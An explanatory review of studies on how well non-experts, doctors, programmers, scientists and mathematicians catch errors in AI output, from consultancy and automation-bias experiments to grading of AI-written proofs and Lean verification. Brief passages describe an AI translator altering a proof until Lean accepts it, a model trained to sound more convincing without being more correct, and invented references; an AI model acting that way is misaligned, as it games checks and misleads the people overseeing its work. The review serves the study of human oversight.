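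This set-up is a form of open consultancy, in which one AI argues for the answer it chose and the evaluator decides whether to believe it. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. If everyone used the suggested time, participants spent about 1,700 hours on research. They would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every answer. They corrected some of the model's errors but must have rejected at least as many of its correct answers.

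The list may have failed because its suggestions were not very good. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also suspect that some participants worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with four to six in the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered good researchers' scores. But if people mostly defer to the same model, their scores will cluster around the model's own, as they did here.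 The two high scores show that a diligent person could find most of the answers online.

### Why research increased trust in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after researching it. On average, this happened even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

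Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants' notes show how it could work. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another had checked the AI's answer against the research on each suggested point and found that they agreed. A wrong legal or medical answer can contain many true statements, so someone can confirm most of it without finding the mistake.

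People can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose a model is right on 75 of 100 questions, and research exposes 10 of its 25 errors without casting doubt on any right answer. Of the 90 remaining answers, 75 are right, so confidence in each of the 90 should rise from 75% to about 83%. But confidence in the 10 exposed errors should drop to zero, which brings average confidence in the 25 wrong answers down to 50%. People who weigh the evidence properly can therefore become more confident in particular wrong answers, but their average confidence in wrong answers shouldn't normally rise.

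The participants did, which is a sign that something went wrong. Bias may not fully explain this, because GPT-4 had learned from much the same kind of material that people find online. If a common oversimplification of a legal rule misled the model, it could also mislead an unbiased researcher.

The last 39 participants also became more confident in wrong answers, even though they earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right and could research for as long as they liked. Few of them took more than 20 minutes.

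Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and questions with two options. Someone who rejects one of two answers knows to give the other, whereas someone who rejects part of an open-ended report may not know what should replace it. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer model would get more of these questions right, and the experiment can't show whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of its remaining errors.

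### Studies with newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people know something that a newer model gets wrong. More than 420 laypeople and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini separately answered questions on subjects such as science, long documents and deceptive behaviour. Several people answered each question, and their most common answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. On questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the scores were 44% and 68%.

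People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which is k × e in the formula above. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5%. People answered half of all the questions correctly but only about 29% of those the model got wrong. The model's errors were therefore more common on questions people also got wrong, partly because some of the tests were hard for everyone.

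Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have scored about 78%. Xu and colleagues chose between them according to how confident each was, and reached 69.3%. That is 0.4 points better than the model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study. The model was often as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to trust the people instead.

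Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. The gain was 17 points on questions the model had answered correctly and five points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had got wrong. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

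The participants answered 50 of 60 questions correctly on one test of deception, and the model answered 49. They were good at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. Laypeople may remain useful as evaluators for longer on tasks like this, which draw on ordinary experience.

Trusting the AI was usually a good policy in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, because it was usually right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed that advantage. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for either the true or the false claim about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know. Non-experts chose the true claim 51% of the time before hearing the argument and 49% afterwards, so they gained nothing from an adviser they could not simply trust. (Hearing two opposing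 advisers did help, as a later section explains.)

Some people would do better to defer more to AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with access to leading 2025 models often scored lower than the models alone, and novices who deferred more tended to score higher.

People can also fail to get a good answer from a model that can give one. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that chose its own sources. The experiment tested the whole conversation, including whether users gave the model the information it needed, so the gap doesn't measure how well they judged its answers.

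*But it sounded confident* examined how people judge medical advice from a chatbot. Participants often recognised inaccurate advice, and it made little difference whether the chatbot phrased it confidently or tentatively. They were more likely to miss errors when the symptoms were ambiguous or the condition seemed low-risk.

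## Doctors, programmers and scientists checking AI work

Non-specialists miss some errors because they don't know the subject. Doctors, programmers and scientists also miss many errors when they check AI work in their own fields.

There is strong evidence that these experts miss errors in AI work, mixed evidence that they miss more errors in AI work than in human work, and hardly any evidence on whether they miss more as models improve. Researchers can test the first claim by planting known errors and counting how many the experts miss. To test the second, they also need work that people did, or that the experts believe people did. To test the third, they need output from weaker and stronger models.

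### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated answering patients' messages with AI help. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four.

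Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. That makes at least 52 misses, and the average implies only about 53 out of a possible 80, so the errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and the result can't be due to one unusually subtle error. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught more errors in a colleague's drafts.

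*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received these unchanged, and half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

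Doctors who did not know which group each participant was in graded the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, this 14.4-point gap in correct diagnoses amounts to nearly 29 points on those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether participants with flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

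A later trial with the same kind of planted errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), suggests that doctors can correct some of these errors when something prompts them to check the advice. Its 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The lights may have made these doctors more careful, but also showed them which advice to doubt.

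### Shared mistakes and misleading advice

A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half, chosen at random.

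When the assistant's favoured diagnosis was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% when it was hidden. Since a hidden suggestion can't influence the doctor, about seven in ten of the matches with visible suggestions would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

The assistant also helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. So doctors can accept some bad advice and still do better with an AI than without it. However, at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors working without it could not consult any other source.

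Experience offers a little protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
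|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the more experienced radiologists did noticeably better only when the suggestions were wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures include any mistakes the radiologists would have made unaided. The study did not hide suggestions, as Cusacovich and colleagues' study did, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes there were.

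Doctors may keep believing wrong AI advice even when their patients' results contradict it. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system classified fictitious patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment, although all of them were equally sensitive. Doctors treated a series of these patients and saw the results, but struggled to learn from them that the classification was wrong.

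### What reviewers missed before AI

Experts missed many errors in human work long before they had AI output to check. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn sent reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers had only a small effect.

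The catch rate for the first paper was therefore about 29%, slightly lower than the 33% for the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study. The two tasks may not be equally hard, but a catch rate of one-third is not in itself evidence that AI work is unusually hard to check.

Experts can do far better when the errors are simpler and finding them is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who planted common errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right, in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Since catch rates vary this much with the type of error and the task, a fair comparison of AI and human work has to use the same types of error and the same task.

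### Does it matter who the author is?

Experts might miss more errors in AI work because they trust the AI, or because its errors are harder to see than a person's. Some researchers have isolated the effect of trust by changing only the work's stated author.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 265 doctors to each diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Of the doctors, 138 were radiologists and the rest specialised in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

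Both groups of doctors were nearly 40% more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the labelled source of the advice made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had written it, but this did not make them less likely to follow it.

Individual doctors differed widely. About 28% of the radiologists rejected the wrong advice both times, and almost as many gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other doctors, who had less experience with X-rays, 17% rejected the wrong advice both times and 42% gave the wrong diagnosis both times.

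Experiments with programmers have mostly produced similar results. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before modern AI coding tools existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI called CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

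Participants spent longer looking at code with an AI label, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, the researchers' measure of thoroughness, did not change. The AI label therefore did not make these programmers careless. Khojah and colleagues had planted faults in the files but did not record who found them, so the study does not show whether the extra time helped.

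*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that did score programmers' verdicts. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code change, varying the complexity of the code and whether the change appeared to come from a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect changes, whoever had supposedly written them.

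Two smaller studies that Rahman and colleagues describe did find effects, and neither suggests that people trust machines too much. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-made. Tang and colleagues found that 28 participants checked AI-generated code more and did better at some parts of the task when they knew that AI had written it.

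Rahman and colleagues' own study is a survey of 239 developers who review "pull requests", which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Most said that they were stricter with AI:

- 64.9% initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones.
- 61.1% wanted more evidence before they approved an AI-written change.
- 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

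These answers describe what developers believe they do. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study also expressed less confidence in AI advice, but they followed it as often as human advice. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of public code repositories in which many changes written by AI agents received no human review. Even reviewers who really are stricter may be no better at telling good code from bad.

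The experiments with labels all keep the work the same, so they can't show whether the errors that AI systems actually make are harder to see than human ones. To test that, experts would have to review real AI and human work on the same tasks, with a known correct verdict on each piece.

An experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also summarise, comes closer. Forty-seven people did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. But participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, so the result does not separate what the assistant produced from how well people checked it.

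### Research ideas before and after testing

The best evidence that experts overrate AI work more than human work comes from studies of research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write ideas and to review them without knowing which came from an AI. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas, but slightly less feasible.

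In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent over 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whether each idea had come from a person or an AI. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

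If the second-round scores are more accurate, the first reviewers overestimated the AI's ideas more than the human ones. But those reviewers were predicting how well an untested plan would turn out, not checking finished work for errors, and the AI's plans may simply have sounded more promising. The second-round scores are also opinions, though based on much more information.

Reviewers of finished papers sometimes miss errors that anyone could check. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 invented references in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Nobody knows how many other invented references the reviewers caught, so the figures do not show what share reviewers catch. Reviewers may also not see checking references as part of their job.

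Scientists can overlook mistakes in an AI's account of their own papers. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists check an AI system's answers to questions about papers they had written. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. After receiving a structured list of 20 kinds of error, they also found problems they had missed, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come partly from taking a second look.

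Expertise still made a difference in that project's earlier stage, which compared comments from scientists and an AI developer. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. The developer noted only that the answer lacked detail, while a scientist saw that it left out the main test, which had provided most of the lessons for improving the array.

### AI-written machine learning and alignment research

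AI systems now do part of the research on AI, including research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. No published study appears to measure, against a gold label, how accurately experts judge AI-written alignment research or complete machine learning papers written by AI. Si and colleagues' two studies come closest, because the ideas in them concerned language models and other experts tested those ideas.

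*AInstein* (2025) is easy to mistake for such a study. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *AInstein*, took problems from papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference and had language models propose solutions without seeing the originals. Twenty AI researchers then compared pairs of solutions without knowing who had written them. Leaving out ties, the results for AI solutions against the researchers' own were as follows:

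| Question | AI solution preferred |
|---|---|
| Which is more likely to solve the problem? | 73.5% |
| Which is more original? | 65.2% |
| Which is more feasible? | 52.6% (not significant) |

When the experts were confident in their choice, they preferred the AI's solution even more often, 77.4% of the time. But nobody carried out the AI's proposals, so it is unknown how many would have worked. Si and colleagues' first reviewers also judged only written plans, and they turned out to have been too generous to the AI. The experts in *AInstein* may have made the same mistake, or the AI's solutions may have been better.

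In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science projects from choosing the question to writing up the results. Without human involvement, 72% of the projects had critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that did not match the results. When people had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish, the failure rate was 16%. The study did not measure how well people checked the work.

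That version also replaced the AI's data-processing code with fixed programs, so human approval accounts for only part of the improvement. In a further 80 projects, each change appeared to help on its own. Zhu and colleagues did not record how often the people at the checkpoints approved bad work or stopped good work.

Alignment research would be harder to score than either of these. For example, a method for making models honest may work on today's models and fail on more capable ones. Researchers might then have to wait years after the experts' verdicts for the gold label. They could avoid the wait by planting flaws in alignment papers, as Schroter and colleagues did in medical ones, but that would only test whether experts catch flaws that people already know how to create.

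### Whether experts miss more as models improve

None of these studies compares the share of errors that experts catch in the work of weaker and stronger models. ChatGPT-4o supplied the advice in the trial of 44 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1 in the trial of 72, but the researchers chose the errors in both. Planted errors do not become subtler just because the model is newer, so they can show whether people check a better model less carefully, but not whether its own mistakes are harder to see.

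Better models also write more fluently, which might make their mistakes more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but identifies no study that tested it directly.

The closest test in medicine used one model and varied how it presented its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with medical images. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a brief answer, with a step-by-step explanation, or at the top of a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications.

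| Format | Average length | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 63 words | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 4 of 20 | 30% |
| Ranked list | 209 words | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |

Radiologists were about as likely to repeat errors from the step-by-step explanations as from the brief answers, even though the explanations were three times as long. Radiologists who saw the explanations were also 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall than the control group. A more elaborate answer therefore doesn't always make an error more convincing.

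The ranked lists did much worse, perhaps because a list that looks like a doctor's own reasoning seems more thorough. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and each percentage is based on at most seven cases. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step explanations no longer had a significant advantage.

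The closest evidence in software is still Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Training made their model more convincing but did not make it correct more often, so the result does not show what happens when a model becomes more capable.

One reason for the gap is that such studies need more expert reviews as models improve. Suppose experts catch 60% of an older model's errors and 45% of a newer one's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 173 independent verdicts on wrong outputs from each model. If the older model is wrong 25% of the time and the newer one 5%, experts must review about 690 outputs from the older model and 3,460 from the newer one to encounter that many errors in each.

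Researchers can reduce the experts' work by selecting wrong answers in advance, as Wen and colleagues did, but they must first determine for themselves which of thousands of outputs are correct. The experts would also see errors far more often than they do at work, and might check more carefully as a result.

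## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

AI systems now write research-level mathematical proofs, and experts judge them. A computer can sometimes check afterwards whether a proof is right, a test that medicine and most of science lack. Such checks also expose mistakes in the human work that experts use as their standard.

### How experts graded the First Proof solutions

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved themselves but not yet published. The project held three rounds in 2026, and experts formally graded the last two.

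The February round ended with only an online discussion. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them, Scientific American reported. After expert feedback, OpenAI conceded that one of its ten proofs, which it had been confident in, was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The company still thought at least five of the others were probably right.

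In the June round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts who met at Harvard for two days graded 39 solutions from four AI systems. Two or three experts read each solution without knowing which system had written it, or about three reports per expert. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*), although a paper spends much of that time waiting.

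| Final grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clearly salvageable strategy | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to fix the problem without checking the correction. Howlett calls this threshold "somewhat murky" and gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten. The disagreements Abouzaid and colleagues describe were between neighbouring grades. For example, the referees of one solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions.

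The referees could agree and still be wrong, and nobody knows how many errors they missed in the 17 solutions that passed. They also had advantages that referees of new results lack. The proofs were at most 12 pages long, and the problems came with human solutions for comparison. One solution copied parts of a published paper almost line by line without citing it, and that paper's author appears to have been one of the problem's referees.

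The solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. One cited a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, from a paper that contains no such theorem. Another cited a real result as holding everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a weaker condition that allows exceptions. The referees caught this error, but Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would find it hard to pinpoint.

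The weakest system made cruder mistakes. It failed on nine of the ten problems, two of them because it tried to prove something false. In other cases it described its own solution as incomplete. This fits the argument that obvious errors disappear first as systems improve, though technical faults had disrupted some of this system's work.

In October, another 30 experts spent two days grading five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that leaving a problem blank would score better than submitting a wrong proof. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, a university system that combines several companies' models, got nine right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. Anthropic's entry got three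 right and left five blank.

The best systems clearly improved between the two rounds, but the results can't show whether the referees became more or less accurate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Researchers could measure the referees' accuracy by converting the solutions that passed into a form a computer can check and counting the errors it finds.

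### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is the best-known program for such checks. Mathematicians or AI systems write a statement and its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) explains that no gap can then go unnoticed.

There are a few technical ways around Lean's check. Code can contain "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing piece of proof, or assume extra axioms, but both are easy to search for. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, which can let it accept a false statement as proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, therefore recommends several tests before anyone trusts AI-written code.

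The larger problem is that Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their code mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The theorem is now trivial, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. Lean will accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture.

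People must therefore read the statement and every definition it relies on, but they can skip most of the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives the example of a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement. Its main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and a software tool picks out 14 of them for people to check.

Even a short statement can be hard to formalise correctly. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 problems, for which AI wrote the formal versions of 18 fairly simple ones. These passed an initial review, but Epoch says it has no Lean experts and warns that they may still contain errors.

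### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI said that the manuscripts fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that one had a sign error and the other two depended on its result. None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that share depends on how many manuscripts people had read carefully in four days, so it isn't an error rate.

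About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, by Xena's count, but the code does not always prove the paper's main result. About 38 of 290 theorems with code had a formal version that did not state the main theorem, according to a passage of Xena's post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Its code proves only a corollary from the paper, though Xena calls that an impressive achievement in itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved its main theorem.

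That leaves about 250 theorems whose code at least states the main result. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet tested OpenAI's code systematically. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, describes HumanLean, a tool that flags mismatches between AI-written proofs and their formal versions. Cole reports that a test on nine papers found no errors, but nine papers are too few to be very reassuring. If 28% of papers had errors, a random sample of nine would still have no errors about 5% of the time.

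### Formal proofs that do not match the written ones

A formal proof can be valid, and prove the right theorem, while the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this happens when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. They distinguish two tasks:

- **Proving the theorem.** The formal statement is already correct, and the AI has to produce any proof of it that Lean accepts. It may use the written proof as a guide.
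- **Translating the text.** The AI has to reproduce every definition, statement and argument with its original meaning.

Lean's acceptance of a formal proof is weak evidence that the written proof is correct, because an AI that meets a mistake while translating can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues found several translations in which the formal proof did not match the written one. One was of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. In a news report on the finding, Reed (2026) locates the discrepancy in Lemma 8.6, where m + 4 became m + 5.

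A mismatch like this matters to people who read the written proof to learn the method or who reuse one of its lemmas, because they may trust an argument that nobody has verified. It does not undermine the theorem that Lean checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. In their analysis, resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. But this result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't stop a person from working out what one particular theorem means, or an author from explaining it. *PaperFormalizer* relies on the author to clarify any statement that can be read in more than one way.

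### Errors that AI finds in human mathematics

Human authors and referees also miss errors, and AI systems have become good at finding them. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026) describes a study in which Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before peer review. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

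| Most serious problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

These figures leave out flawed proofs of true theorems, because true theorems have no counterexamples. Major errors fell sharply, but the counts are small: two papers in the later group had them, and the earlier rate would have produced about eight. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. As another explanation, he suggests that more of the recent papers were partly written by AI, and that errors in AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to detect. If so, AI judges would have the same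 weakness that researchers suspect in human evaluators.

Peer review also misses errors. Zeilberger (December 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Lean version of one of his papers had exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma. The lemma was true and the proof was easy to fix. Zeilberger suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma. Believing a statement can make people check its proof less carefully, which is a particular risk with AI systems that usually get the answer right.

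A month earlier, people using AI had found problems in a far larger piece of human work, according to *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), a report from Taiwan. Alessandro Masullo had spent 12 years on a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, and the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the proof became public, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Comparing those eight hours with Conrad's months is unfair to him, since he had already given extensive comments and Masullo acknowledged that the draft was unfinished. The chapter that should have reached the conclusion was only a placeholder.

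On the day the draft appeared, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had written a proof of the conjecture with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long, mostly in Lean. Several outsiders compiled it on their own computers, and Lean accepted it. This let them check the logic without reading the proof, while Masullo's readers had to find the problems in the text.

AI checks can also miss errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI examine a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, all of them real, but he doesn't know how many it missed in the rest. In an earlier post, theHigherGeometer wrote that a critic, probably using AI, had found a false lemma in one of his papers but missed a wrong definition that the later results relied on. The referee had also missed the definition.

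An AI judge can also reject correct work. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge compared AI-written proofs with a longer human proof and marked three of them wrong for leaving out a case. Two authors with mathematical training found that the statement did not require that case and that all three proofs were correct.

### When the human answer is wrong

The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had to correct their own reference solutions after GPT-6 Astra gave different answers. Simpler answer keys also contain errors. Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, the practice-exam question set used by Bowman and colleagues, and examined 69 disputed questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong in 63 cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

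Faults like these lower an evaluator's measured catch rate, and they lower it more as models improve, as in the worked example with Models A and B. Researchers can correct the labels, but they tend to check only where a model and a label disagree, so they are likely to miss cases where the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution. These corrections will therefore raise a model's score more reliably than they reveal its errors. To avoid this, researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of the answers that match the labels.

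Later studies also use experts' verdicts as the correct labels. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses First Proof's June referee reports to test AI graders on 16 proofs with 24 known errors. If an AI grader finds an error the referees missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. A Lean proof would be a better label for a theorem if people have checked the statement, but it could not show whether a written proof is sound, as the Navier–Stokes case demonstrates.

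### Is human attention the bottleneck?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which mathematicians read a proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, whose release they call "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". The process depends on scarce human attention, and AI can produce dense proofs much faster than people can absorb them. They argue that if companies flood the literature, mathematicians will no longer be able to separate good work from bad.

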